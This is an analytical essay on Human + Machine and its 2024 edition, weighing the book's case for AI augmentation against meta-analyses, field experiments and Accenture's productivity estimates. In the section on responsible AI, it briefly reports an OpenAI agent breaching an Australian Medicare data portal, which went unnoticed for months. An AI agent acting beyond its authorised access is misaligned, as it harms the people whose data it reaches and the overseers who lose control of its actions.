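# Paul Daugherty on generative AI and the 2024 edition of Human + Machine

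## The 2018 book and what the 2024 edition changed

*Human + Machine: Reimagining Work in the Age of AI* is a management book by Paul R. Daugherty and H. James Wilson, two long-time executives of the consulting and technology services company Accenture. Harvard Business Review Press published it in March 2018 and released an updated and expanded edition on 10 September 2024. Daugherty and Wilson argue that companies gain most from artificial intelligence through augmentation, where AI helps a person do a task better or faster, rather than automation, where AI does the task without the person.

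Generative AI, which produces text, images, code or other content in response to instructions, arrived between the two editions. Its best-known form is the large language model (LLM), which is trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce language. LLMs power ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022. Daugherty and Wilson based their original case on factory robots, customer-service chatbots and software that predicts machine breakdowns. The new edition adds generative AI to that case and leaves its structure almost unchanged.

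### The authors and their employers

Daugherty spent 38 years at Accenture. When the first edition appeared, he was chief technology and innovation officer and Wilson was managing director of information technology and business research at Accenture Research, they told the radio program Knowledge at Wharton. Daugherty also came to run Accenture's technology business, which had 400,000 employees and more than $40 billion in revenue, according to his biography at the interview series CXOTalk. He gave up that job in September 2023 and returned to the title he had held in 2018, Consulting Magazine (2023) reported.

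Accenture announced Daugherty's retirement in June 2024. CIMdata's *Accenture Announces Leadership Appointments* (2024) reported that he would leave his post on 31 August and that Karthik Narain and Bhaskar Ghosh would divide his duties from 1 September. The new edition therefore came out ten days after he left the post, although the publisher's description of *Human + Machine, Updated and Expanded* (2024) still presents him and his co-author as "Accenture technology leaders". He stayed on as a part-time senior technology adviser. He has since become AI Advisory Chair at the private equity firm TPG, according to his Stanford HAI profile, and he personally invests in startups.

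Both firms have a commercial interest in AI adoption. Accenture sells the advice and engineering that companies buy when they install AI, and Daugherty said in the 2018 Wharton interview that no part of its business had ever grown as fast. TPG makes money when the companies it invests in become more valuable, and AI is one way to raise their value. The book's royalties go to education and retraining programs, so Wilson and Daugherty's stake is in the advice rather than in book sales. *Embracing Gen AI at Work* (Wilson and Daugherty, 2024), a companion article to the new edition, recommends several providers of online courses, including Udacity, and discloses that Accenture had recently bought it. It is also easier for a consultant to tell a client's staff that AI will augment their work than that it will replace them. These interests don't make the argument wrong, but they are a reason to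 want evidence from outside Accenture.

### The argument of 2018

Daugherty said the research began in about 2016 in response to the negative tone of public discussion, which framed the subject as human versus machine. Digital Trends, a technology news site, contrasted the book with a PricewaterhouseCoopers estimate that 38 percent of American jobs may be at risk by the 2030s and a 2016 White House report that warned of millions of displaced workers.

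In *Human + Machine*, Daugherty and Wilson (2018) study business processes rather than counting jobs as the forecasters did. A business process is the chain of steps by which a company builds a car, settles a claim or hires a graduate. They divide the history of these processes into three waves. The first brought standardized processes, as when Henry Ford broke car making into steps that managers could measure and optimize one by one. The second brought automated processes, which emerged in the 1970s and peaked in the 1990s with business process reengineering, when desktop computers, large databases and other software took over back-office tasks. Daugherty and Wilson accept that companies in this period generally used machines to replace people. In an excerpt on Thrive Global, they name factory workers, bookkeepers, bank tellers and travel agents among those who lost out.

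In their account, the third and present wave consists of adaptive processes. Real-time data determines what happens next, rather than a fixed sequence of steps, so the process can differ from one customer or one day to another. *Start Imagining a Future of Human + Machine*, an essay for the bookseller Porchlight Books, describes a company that rebuilt its hiring around AI and kept people for the last round, where they meet the remaining candidates and decide whom to hire. The average time to hire fell from four months to four weeks. Recruiters spent 75 percent less time reviewing applications, although twice as many came in.

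Daugherty and Wilson expect workers to fare better in this wave than in the last because people and machines are good at different things. In insurance claims, AI gathers the data and makes a preliminary analysis, while human claims processors resolve the complex cases and deal with unhappy customers. They place such shared work in a "missing middle" between purely human and purely machine work, which they call missing because almost nobody talks about it and few companies are working on it. It includes work in which people develop, train and manage AI systems and work in which AI systems extend what people can do. Wilson told Knowledge at Wharton that about 9 percent of companies were using AI to reimagine old processes rather than just make them more efficient, and Wladawsky-Berger (2018), in a summary of the book, puts the share at around 10 percent.

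The claims example also shows a weakness in the argument. Gathering the data without the claims processor automates that task, but it may also improve the processor's job as a whole, which is augmentation. Calling it automation or augmentation doesn't tell us how many processors the insurer will keep employing. The same is true of recruiters who need a quarter of the time they used to need. Daugherty and Wilson concede that replacement "may be true for certain jobs". For the rest, their case assumes that companies will put the freed hours to new use, which depends at least as much on managers as on technology.

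To those managers they offer five principles: mindset, experimentation, leadership, data and skills, or MELDS.

Mindset means that managers redesign a whole process around the missing middle instead of looking at individual steps as candidates for automation. Experimentation follows because a company with its own process cannot copy best practice from an industry leader. It has to learn by trial and error which work people should do alone and which they should share with a machine. Leadership means that executives commit to responsible use from the start, make sure people can explain the results, ensure accountability for what algorithms do, provide retraining, and take care that employees who work with AI do not lose their sense of agency. Data calls for a "supply chain" that runs across departments and includes by-products such as the cookies left by web browsing. Skills refers to eight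 "fusion skills", the book's term for the abilities people need to work well with AI.

Daugherty and Wilson say they found these principles in use at leading companies. Studying such companies is a sensible way to collect ideas, but it provides only weak evidence that the ideas work. A company that is already doing well can better afford experiments, clean data and retraining, so its use of the principles may partly be a result of its success.

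### What the new edition changed

The largest addition is a new first chapter, *What You Need to Know about Generative AI*. Its topics include foundation models, which are large models, trained on broad data, that a company can adapt to many tasks. Every later chapter moves down by one, so the factory chapter is now the second and the leader's guide is the eighth.

The book has grown from 264 pages to 336. Business-book reviewer Bob Morris gives page numbers for many passages in his review of the new edition, also titled *Human + Machine*. Based on those numbers, the new chapter takes up roughly 25 of the 72 extra pages. Additions elsewhere look modest. The brief history of AI is seven pages long, up from five according to the 2018 index, and the chapter on responsible AI is about 24 pages, up from 21. A looser page layout could explain some of these increases.

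Both editions have an introduction titled *What's Our Role in the Age of AI?*, and the online library O'Reilly carries the opening of each. The 2018 introduction begins in a BMW plant in Dingolfing, Germany, where a worker prepares a gear casing and a lightweight robot arm lowers a twelve-pound gear into it. The 2024 introduction begins with the debate over jobs. Daugherty and Wilson write that an "overwhelming majority of observers" had predicted that automation would eliminate millions of jobs, while a few dissenters expected leading companies to augment people. They say *Human + Machine* was among the first to make the dissenters' case. They add that companies adopted AI faster after the pandemic began and that "jobs didn't disappear".

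This is a fair description of the years from 2018 to 2023, but it proves less than its place at the start of the book suggests. The first source in the 2024 notes is an *Economist* editorial of 30 November 2023, one year after the release of ChatGPT, when few companies had rebuilt work around an LLM. The forecasts also looked further ahead, and an estimate for the 2030s could not yet be judged in 2024. The claim to have been early is somewhat overstated too. Mark T. Peters, a retired US Air Force officer who reviewed the first edition for Air University Press, pointed out that people had studied the integration of human and machine for generations, and cited Norbert Wiener's *Cybernetics* of 1948.

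A smaller cut in the factory chapter has a similar effect. In the Perlego sample of the 2018 edition, Daugherty and Wilson write that industrial workers felt they had been dealt a losing hand and had "ample reason" to feel so. They cite the loss of five million US manufacturing jobs since 2000, about half of them through efficiency gains and automation. The 2024 version of *The Self-Aware Factory Floor* omits that figure and goes straight from the losing hand to their original response, "But things aren't as clear cut as they might first seem." They may have dropped the figure because it was old, and they still acknowledge that machines replaced many people during the wave of automation.

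The 2024 edition changes little in the middle of the book. *Rearing Your Algorithms Right*, on the human roles in developing and deploying AI, still opens with Melissa Cefkin, an anthropologist who worked on self-driving cars at Nissan, but now describes her job in the past tense. *Super Results from Everyday People* begins with the same paragraph about building a chair from scratch in both editions, though its subtitle changed from "Three Ways AI Unleashes New Levels of Productivity" to "How AI Unleashes Productivity, Growth, and Creativity".

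Generative AI is more prominent in the last chapters. Daugherty and Wilson opened the 2018 leader's guide by restating the missing middle and asking what managers should do about it. They open the 2024 guide with the speed of generative AI, which they say is moving faster in business than any technology before it. In the 2018 conclusion, they started with the fear of job displacement and quoted a study that warned of "long-term misery for all". In the 2024 conclusion, they instead start by calling generative AI a "dramatic escalation" of the partnership they had described. They cite an estimate of more than $10 trillion in added value by 2038 and say that LLMs could affect 40 percent of US working hours.

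### What they kept, and the 1,500 organizations

In the passages that Morris quotes from the revised introduction, Daugherty and Wilson place generative AI inside the third wave, rather than in a fourth, and say that it will give many more workers access to AI. They keep the sentence that denies wholesale replacement, with a slightly different word order, and still describe people and machines in the missing middle as "symbiotic partners". Accenture's *Human + Machine* page, which is dated 2020 but describes the new edition, lists six hybrid human-machine roles, five principles and eight fusion skills, the same numbers as in the 2018 edition. The publisher called the six roles "entirely new" in both 2018 and 2024.

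The stated research base is also the same. In 2018 the publisher described the book as the product of "experience and research with 1,500 organizations". The 2024 description repeats the phrase but spells out the number. Accenture's slightly different wording makes the update itself appear to be based on research across 1,500 organizations.

Daugherty and Wilson almost certainly carried the figure of 1,500 over from the first edition. A second round of research probably would not have reached exactly 1,500 again, and neither the publisher nor Accenture mentions one. Their companion article reports a newer survey, conducted in 2024, of 7,000 professionals. In it, 94 percent said they were ready to learn new skills for generative AI, and 5 percent said their employers were training staff on a significant scale. The publisher and Accenture do not cite that survey as a basis for the book. It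 is also not entirely clear what the original 1,500 were, since Wladawsky-Berger describes a survey of more than 1,500 practitioners, while Morris's review of the first edition refers to more than 1,500 organizations.

Daugherty and Wilson finished their research for the first edition by early 2018, when hardly any company was using LLMs. That research can support their claims about robots, chatbots and predictive software in the companies of that time, but it cannot show how people work with LLMs, so the new edition's claims about generative AI need other evidence.

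### Reviews

Reviews of the new edition were kind but not very searching. Morris called it a "brilliant, substantial contribution to thought leadership" and recommended it to all senior executives, in a review that consists mostly of quotations and page references. The National CIO Review's descriptive notice of *Human + Machine* mentions that Daugherty and Wilson discuss the limitations and operational difficulties of adopting AI, but contains no assessment of how well they do so. Some of the praise on Accenture's page is older than the edition it advertises. The page lists the economist Erik Brynjolfsson as a director at MIT, which he left for Stanford in 2020.

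The criticism comes from reviews of the first edition. In *Don't Fear the Robots*, a review for the book-summary service getAbstract, David Meyer found the argument persuasive but the discussion "fanciful", and thought that the future jobs it describes "seem unlikely". Peters strongly recommended the book but found it not technical enough and many of its proposals simplistic ("buy the machine, train the algorithm, and watch the cash mount up"). He wrote that graphics processors were expensive, and that although an average programmer could get a generic machine-learning system running in 15 minutes, fitting one to a company's problem took a great deal of skill.

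Generative AI has resolved part of that complaint. In the 2024 leader's guide, Daugherty and Wilson point to open-source foundation models, smaller models that almost any company can afford, and interfaces that let employees give instructions in ordinary language. A company no longer has to train its own algorithm before it can begin, but it still has to fit the system to its own data and problems and check the output. In the companion article, Wilson and Daugherty warn that errors are inevitable even after careful data engineering, and they leave it to the user to catch them.

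## How generative AI is fitted into the case for augmentation

Daugherty and Wilson see generative AI as an escalation of the human-machine partnership they described in 2018, because anyone who can write a sentence can now direct an AI system.

### The new first chapter

The chapter opens with AlphaFold2, a system from Alphabet's DeepMind that predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its chain of amino acids. In the O'Reilly extract, Daugherty and Wilson write that the excitement over LLMs has obscured this system. A protein's structure is key to what it does. Researchers had solved about 170,000 structures in more than half a century, while AlphaFold2 can predict some 200 million, covering almost every known protein.

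AlphaFold2 shows that AI can do more than chat, but it is weak support for an argument about ease of use. Its input is a sequence of amino acids rather than a request in ordinary language, and its users are mostly scientists. It also automated much of the work of finding a protein's structure and left biologists free to use the results, similar to how AI gathers the data for claims processors in the insurance example.

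According to the page list in Morris's review, Daugherty and Wilson then put generative AI in context, explain foundation models, discuss "no regrets" bets and strategic bets, and advise companies on getting started. Daugherty had discussed similar topics in CXOTalk's *Accenture and Generative AI* (July 2023). He distinguished generative AI from diagnostic AI, which might spot a manufacturing defect, and from predictive AI, which might forecast a retailer's sales. He said companies used to need a separate data science project for each such problem but can now reuse one foundation model for many.

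In that interview, he described a "no regrets" use as one that today's technology can support, that has a sound business case, and that carries a risk the company can manage. He expected most early uses to keep a "human in the loop", meaning that a person reviews the output or makes the decision. In one of his examples, a model drafts regulatory documents for a drug company and people review them at the final stage.

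In CXOTalk's *AI Reality Check*, an interview from September 2025, Daugherty complained of companies that proudly showed him a hundred uses of AI. He told them to bet on five or seven that would improve their main performance measures. One consumer goods company started by finding better leads for its sales staff, then made larger gains by linking sales to inventory and delivery times. This example applies the 2018 advice about redesigning the whole process to a new tool.

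### From easy access to augmentation

Daugherty thinks generative AI can replace some jobs but that augmentation will be the bigger effect, with at least one AI "co-pilot" for every worker, according to Constellation Research's *Accenture's Paul Daugherty* (2023). He wrote in a Fortune commentary that month, *A.I. will potentially impact 40% of your working hours, according to Accenture* (2023), that AI would automate some tasks in any given job, assist with others and leave the rest unchanged. People would also take on new tasks, such as making sure the systems were accurate.

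Generative AI is easy to use, so people in many jobs could benefit from it. But the person giving it instructions might be either the worker who does the job now or a manager or customer who no longer pays that worker.

Two of Daugherty's own examples show that generative AI can help the people who use it while taking business from others. He told CXOTalk in 2023 that a small business could start communicating in dozens of languages and expand abroad overnight. The owner gains a new ability, but a translator may lose a client. In 2025 he described how Chegg, a learning company, lost customers to AI models that were free or very cheap. Students had better tools and no longer needed Chegg.

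The step from "anyone can use it" to "it will augment and not replace" therefore needs the further premise that people will keep contributing something the AI system cannot supply as well or as cheaply. That could be true because the technology has lasting limits, or because a person and an AI system together do better than either alone.

### Daugherty on the limits of the technology

Daugherty has been enthusiastic about generative AI but skeptical about how far it will go. In May 2023 he said it was probably not the biggest breakthrough to come and that "common sense AI" would bring larger ones. Two months later he told CXOTalk that LLMs were statistical models with "no intelligence" and that human-level AI was "multiple breakthroughs away". He thought the debate about human-level AI distracted people from preventing misuse of the technology they already had.

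Daugherty's view had changed little by September 2025. He told CXOTalk that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he took to mean general-purpose AI that can exceed anything a human can do, was still "far, far, far" off. He acknowledged that eminent people he respected disagreed. He also thought the industry was too focused on LLMs and needed to combine them with symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and logic rather than patterns learned from data. He defined symbolic AI loosely, including "liquid AI", a kind of neural network that also learns from data.

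A year later, this looks too confident, at least for intellectual work. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in the theory of computation. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Scott Aaronson reported that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. Whether or not that counts as intelligence, Daugherty's description of LLMs as statistical models was a poor guide to what they could do.

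DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years, according to *'It's Soon'* (Free Press Journal, October 2026). His co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50 percent and provisionally estimated it at 65 percent, according to *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (Digg, November 2026).

Part of the gap comes from definitions. Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, which is a lower bar than exceeding people at everything, and Legg's "minimal" version sounds lower still. Both men, like Daugherty, also have a stake in the technology. Some evidence supports Daugherty's view. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI (October 2026) asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that the models had not seen. One achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain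 and the other 2 percent.

The mathematical results also bear on Daugherty's call for symbolic AI, because OpenAI formalized several of the proofs in Lean, a symbolic tool that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules. Pairing a model that proposes proofs with a program that checks them is the kind of combination he asked for, and it lets mathematicians rely on the result without trusting the model.

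The order of events, however, counts against Daugherty's claim that symbolic techniques would propel AI to its next level. On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The Lean version, which confirmed the proof, followed the next day (OpenAI, October 2026, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*). The models had therefore made the discovery before the symbolic check began. Lean could still have helped earlier, if developers used it in training to grade the models' attempts. On balance, the proofs support Daugherty's view of how to make AI reliable but count against his view of what it needed to advance.

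Much of Daugherty's business advice holds whether or not AI keeps improving. He said in 2025 that if AI stopped improving that day, companies would still need five or ten years to adopt what it could already do. His case for augmentation depends more on how AI develops, because it relies on there being things people can do that AI systems cannot.

### Responsible AI

Daugherty's early statements on responsible AI were general. In the Fortune commentary, he wanted the use of generative AI to be "responsible by design" and called on policymakers and businesses to create "a collaborative governance approach" that would keep AI safe, inclusive and ethical while allowing experiments.

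In the 2023 interview, Daugherty said that a company should list every AI system it uses, assess the risk of each one and know how it has reduced that risk. It can do this even if employees have already started using AI without any rules. Accenture reported on this to its own board. He also said that companies cannot use some of the large models for problems that require an exact explanation of how a system reached its answer. For other problems, being open about the data and the process may be enough.

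In 2025 Daugherty told CXOTalk that fewer than 20 percent of companies were "really doing responsible AI", and that even this was probably generous. Most had principles such as fairness, privacy, security and explainability, he said, but few had built them into processes like software engineering, and few had the tools to track each use of AI, its risk and what was being done about it. He cited no survey for the figure, so it is best read as his impression from seeing many companies.

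In that interview, he stressed lost trust more than any other risk. He said deepfakes and other misuse could tarnish a company's brand, and argued that companies that earned trust would have a competitive advantage. He also warned that badly designed systems could be brittle, and recommended the writing of Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, on the danger of treating AI as conscious. He wanted "balanced" regulation that encouraged innovation and prevented real harms such as deepfakes.

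Daugherty discussed which kinds of work AI would affect, but not what would happen to people who lost their jobs. He also did not discuss employees who accept wrong answers from AI, criminals who use AI to attack computer systems, or AI agents that exceed their instructions.

The most surprising omission is agents, because Daugherty told companies to plan for agents working alongside their staff. An AI agent uses software tools to carry out a multi-step task by itself, so a mistake can do damage before anyone reviews it. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the government did not learn of it until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026).

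His appeal to self-interest has a related gap. A company that cares about its brand has a reason to prevent harms that customers will notice and blame on it. It has much less reason to protect former employees or strangers. Regulation could cover those cases, but the word "balanced" does not specify what a law should require.

### Whether people with AI do better than either alone

In his Fortune commentary, Daugherty cited MIT and Stanford research as suggesting a 14 percent productivity gain "beyond what a chatbot or human can do alone". This description is wrong, because the researchers compared customer-service agents who had an AI assistant with agents who did not, and never tested a chatbot alone. They showed that the assistant helped people, which is a weaker claim than saying the combination outperformed both humans and chatbots.

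Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested the stronger claim in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* They gathered 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments yielded 370 effect sizes, expressed as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples.

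People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64. But they did worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). If only task performance mattered, a company would on average have done better to use only the better performer, whether that was the person or the AI system.

The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. Where people outperformed the AI system, the combination beat both by 0.46. Where the AI system outperformed people, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the AI system alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks:

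| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In nearly all the experiments, a person made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that only people who are good at a task know when to overrule the AI system. If so, better models are a problem for Daugherty and Wilson's argument, because more work will resemble the hotel review experiment as AI overtakes people at more tasks.

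Generative AI might have been an exception. The combinations showed a loss in decision tasks, where people chose among fixed options, but a gain of 0.19 in tasks that involved creating something. That gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, although it differed significantly from the loss. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) also points out that the experiments predate frontier language models and mostly tested systems that sort things into categories, so the results may not apply to current AI.

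In *AutoAnalysis*, the same researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) later collected 1,955 effect sizes for generative AI from 420 peer-reviewed papers and found much the same pattern. On average, people with generative AI did better than people alone, by an effect size of 0.53, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35 (95 percent confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52).

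The second figure rests on much less evidence than the first, since only 54 experiments also tested the AI system alone. Without the outliers, the loss shrinks to 0.20. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The experiments also varied widely, so the average is a poor guide to any particular workplace. Even so, two largely separate bodies of research now support the same conclusion, and the age of the AI systems in the earlier studies is no longer a good reason to dismiss it.

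Some combinations of people and AI do outperform both. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 realistic written cases. Groups of people and AI models were more accurate than either alone because they made different errors, which canceled out. But this method pools several opinions, which is quite different from giving one doctor an AI co-pilot.

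Another condition is that an AI system's confidence should be lower when it is more likely to be wrong. In an experiment reported in *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), every AI system was right 66 percent of the time, but some gave more reliable confidence ratings than others. People who worked with the systems that had more reliable ratings were more likely to outperform both the AI and their own unaided judgment. In the 2026 review, Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, though they caution that this comparison cannot establish cause.

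These findings support Daugherty and Wilson's premise less than their advice to redesign whole processes. The experiments suggest that such redesign is necessary, because simply giving a person an AI assistant usually does not produce a team that outperforms both the person and the AI working alone.

The best-known test inside a large company is a field experiment at Procter & Gamble, reported in *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi, Lifshitz and colleagues, 2026, *Organization Science*). The researchers randomly assigned 791 professionals to work alone or in pairs of one commercial and one research specialist, with or without a tool built on GPT-4. Participants worked on real product problems from their own business units in one-day online workshops between May and July 2024. Expert evaluators scored the proposals without knowing who had used AI.

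Pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than individuals without AI, individuals with AI scored 0.37 higher, and pairs with AI scored 0.39 higher. The AI also helped people think beyond their own specialty. Research staff without AI leaned toward technical ideas and commercial staff toward commercial ones, but this difference largely disappeared among those who used it.

This is good evidence that generative AI helped skilled people do better work, but it doesn't show that the combination beat AI alone, because nobody tested GPT-4 alone. The missing comparison matters because a substantial share of participants kept more than 75 percent of the AI's text in their final proposals. Participants with AI were also worse at choosing which of their five ideas to develop. They picked their best idea roughly 37 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for pairs without AI.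 Their final proposals were still better because their ideas were good enough on average to make up for this.

One person with AI matched a pair without it, and Dell'Acqua and colleagues tentatively estimate that about 60 percent of the individual's gain came from AI doing what a teammate would have done. An employer could use this result to manage with fewer people, or it could keep the pairs and give them AI. Pairs with AI were about two and a half times as likely as unaided individuals to produce a proposal in the top tenth.

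Procter & Gamble made gifts to Harvard Business School, which partly funded the research, and one of the researchers had been a paid consultant to the company. The participants were mostly strangers working together for a day, so established teams may behave differently.

### The objection that augmentation becomes automation

The management scholars Sebastian Raisch and Sebastian Krakowski made a more basic objection before ChatGPT existed. In *Artificial Intelligence and Management* (2021), they cited *Human + Machine* as one of three influential books that advise companies to prefer augmentation to automation. They argued that a manager cannot keep the two separate for long, because augmentation often produces the knowledge that makes automation possible.

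Their first example is the bank JP Morgan Chase, where human resources managers worked with an AI system for a year to find reliable signs that a candidate would do well and to remove biased ones. Once they trusted the system, the bank automated the assessment of candidates. At the fragrance company Symrise, master perfumers spent two years correcting and refining a model based on 1.7 million fragrances. The company then automated the generation of new formulas. In both cases, AI augmented the experts' work while they trained the system that later automated the task.

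Automation can also lead to augmentation. After Symrise automated the formulas, its perfumers began working with the system on the steps before and after, setting the customer's requirements and refining the formula they chose. If conditions change, such as when a bank needs different skills, people may have to return to a task the company had automated. Raisch and Krakowski therefore advise companies to manage automation and augmentation together. A company that only automates may lose the expertise it needs to adapt, while one that insists on augmentation may keep funding projects that fail.

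Daugherty and Wilson can best reply that they are talking about whole jobs and processes. Raisch and Krakowski accept that automation and augmentation are distinct for one task at one time, and call the books' arguments "difficult to refute" on those terms. Daugherty has said that AI will automate some tasks within a job. On this reading, the perfumers' example supports him, since they lost one task but kept their profession and gained a better tool.

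That reply works only while enough valuable tasks remain for people. Raisch and Krakowski thought enough would remain, partly because an AI system could do only the specific task it had been trained for. Foundation models, the subject of Daugherty and Wilson's new chapter, have largely removed that limit. Other limits Raisch and Krakowski named have lasted better, above all that a person has to set the goals and take responsibility for the result. But one person can take responsibility for work that used to occupy several, so this protects the human role more than the number of people employed in it.

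## The claims about productivity and economic value

Daugherty and Wilson say generative AI could affect 40 percent of US working hours and will add more than $10 trillion in value by 2038. Both figures come from Accenture models of what companies could do with the technology. Measured gains for individual workers are real, but they are much harder to find in company profits or national statistics.

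### The 40 percent of working hours

Daugherty used the estimate in his May 2023 Fortune commentary and added that it "does not mean 40% of jobs will be eliminated". In the 2024 companion article, Wilson and Daugherty write that generative AI can augment, automate or reinvent "more than 40%" of US work activity.

The 40 percent figure comes from Accenture's 2023 report *A new era of generative AI for everyone*. Accenture's researchers manually identified the 200 tasks that involve language from a list of 332 work tasks in US labor statistics. They estimated that these tasks took up 62 percent of working time, based on the mix of tasks in each occupation and employment in each industry in 2021. They judged that LLMs had a high potential to automate or augment 65 percent of that time, which is about 40 percent of all working time, or 16 hours in a 40-hour week.

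The split between automation and augmentation is awkward for the book. In the industry averages that Accenture published, 31 percent of all working time had higher potential for automation and only 9 percent for augmentation, so automation accounted for more than 12 of the 16 hours. Yet Daugherty expected augmentation to have the bigger effect. Augmentation had the larger share in only three of 22 occupational groups: computing and mathematics, arts and media, and architecture and engineering. In office and administrative support, the most exposed group, the shares were 57 percent for automation and 6 percent for augmentation.

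Accenture's definition of automation reduces the conflict somewhat. It covers tasks that an LLM can transform with "reduced involvement from a human worker", so drafting letters might count as automated even if a clerk checks the AI's drafts. But this means a person may stay involved in both categories, and the line between them depends on the researchers' judgment.

That judgment seems to have changed within a year. In January 2024, *Work, workforce, workers*, by Daugherty and Ellyn Shook, then Accenture's head of human resources, put US exposure at 44 percent and split it almost evenly between automation and augmentation. Its description of the methods keeps the earlier definitions and doesn't explain the change. Accenture's researchers probably sorted the tasks differently, since LLMs almost certainly had not become less able to work alone.

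In September 2025, CXOTalk's host asked Daugherty how the 40 percent estimate had held up. "We were low," he answered, saying that generative AI could affect more than 50 percent of working hours. He also said the original estimate came from research on 1,500 organizations, although Accenture had derived it from occupational statistics. He did not name the newer research.

Accenture's published estimates above 50 percent count more than generative AI:

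| Date | What Accenture counted | Share of hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | LLMs, United States | 40% |
| January 2024 | Generative AI, United States | 44% |
| March 2026 | Software agents and robots, 18 US industries | More than 50% |
| April 2026 | Digital and physical AI, United Kingdom | 82% |

The March 2026 estimate came from a project by Accenture and the Wharton School. An earlier Accenture study from that project, *Humans, AI and Robots* (2025), put exposure in the biopharma industry at about 55 percent with robots included. Software agents alone accounted for roughly 40 percent, compared with the 33 percent that Accenture had given for life sciences in 2023. For the wider study, *The age of co-intelligence*, Crowley, Close and colleagues (2026) had an LLM match each task to one of about 60 agents and robots, and an expert then checked the matches.

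These numbers do not reliably show change over time. Accenture's 2023 estimate for banking was 66 percent, while Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Intelligence may be scalable, but accountability is not’*, reports that the Wharton study put the effect of software agents on banking and capital markets at more than 45 percent, although AI did not get worse at banking in those three years. The gap of some 30 points between the British and American estimates, published a month apart, is also too large to be explained by differences between the two countries' jobs. Daugherty is probably right that AI can now affect more work than in 2023, but Accenture's figures are a poor measure of how much more.

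### From exposure to productivity

Managers can use exposure to decide where to look for gains, but not to predict how large they will be. The size of the gains also depends on how much time AI saves on each task, how many people use it, how long they spend checking the output and what they do with the time left over.

If AI can affect 40 percent of working hours, saves a quarter of the time on those tasks, and is used by half of all workers, it would save 0.40 × 0.25 × 0.50, or 5 percent, of working time. Raising the share of affected hours to 50 percent would increase the saving by only 1.25 percentage points, while extending use to all workers would increase it by 5.

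People who cite the estimate often skip these steps. Jan Willem Van Den Bremen, Accenture's European technology lead, said that generative AI could eventually "free up" about 40 percent of working hours, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accenture Tech Boss Says AI Will Impact 40% of Working Hours* (2023). That would follow from the estimate only if AI completely took over every exposed task. The summary of *Beyond the Buzz*, a Change Agents podcast episode with Daugherty, describes AI as reshaping "40% of jobs", which is close to the misreading he warned against in 2023.

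The British study at least separates potential from use. Accenture's *Generating impact*, the full report behind the 82 percent, reports that employees already use AI for tasks that account for 21 percent of working hours, about a quarter of the potential. But this figure still measures where people use AI rather than what they gain from it.

### The $10 trillion

In the book's conclusion, as O'Reilly reproduces it, Daugherty and Wilson write that generative AI "will create" added value of "more than $10 trillion by 2038". The exact figure in Shook and Daugherty's report is $10.3 trillion, but it has a different meaning there.

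Shook and Daugherty modeled economic growth in 22 countries from 2023 to 2038 under three scenarios and compared each scenario with a baseline from the forecasting firm Oxford Economics.

| Scenario | What companies do | Time to full adoption | Gain over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| People-centric | Focus on augmentation, automate where it works well, and support staff whose jobs change or disappear | 10 years | $17.9 trillion |
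| Cautious | Automate and augment slowly to avoid displacing staff | 15 years | $13.5 trillion |
| Aggressive | Focus entirely on cutting costs and displace many staff | 5 years | $7.6 trillion |

The $10.3 trillion is the difference between the people-centric and aggressive scenarios, an estimate of what the world would gain if companies looked after their workers instead of just cutting costs. In the model, generative AI adds between $7.6 trillion and $17.9 trillion, depending on the scenario. Accenture's infographic for the report includes the condition that organizations must "take a people-centric approach", but the sentence in the book omits it, so a conditional gain reads as a forecast.

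The number puts a price on choosing augmentation over replacement, but it supports the book less strongly than it seems to, because the modelers assumed much of the difference between the two scenarios at the outset. In the aggressive scenario, displaced workers move into jobs that AI is equally likely to take, and unemployment rises. In the people-centric scenario, displacement stays low because companies make an effort to keep it low. The result is an estimate of what good management would be worth if it had these effects, not evidence that it has them.

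Shook and Daugherty also cite earlier Accenture research in which companies that put people alongside data and technology raised productivity by up to 11 percent, compared with 4 percent for those that neglected people. This research is more relevant, although companies that treat their staff well may also be better run in other ways.

Accenture has published other totals. DT Next's *AI has potential to create $6 to $8 tn* describes a report that gave that lower range alongside the same figure of 44 percent of working hours. An Accenture commentary in Fortune (2024) estimated the value for North America at $2.7 trillion over 15 years, or half a percentage point of extra growth a year.

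### Lower estimates from economists

Accenture's *UK Has Potential to Nearly Double Economic Growth* (2024), a later release based on the same three scenarios, makes the company's model easier to compare with others. In it, generative AI raises annual US GDP by 18 percent over the baseline by 2038, which works out at about 1.1 percentage points of extra growth a year.

The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu expects a far smaller effect, with US GDP rising by 1.1 to 1.6 percent in total over ten years, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*. Accenture's yearly gain is roughly seven to ten times as large.

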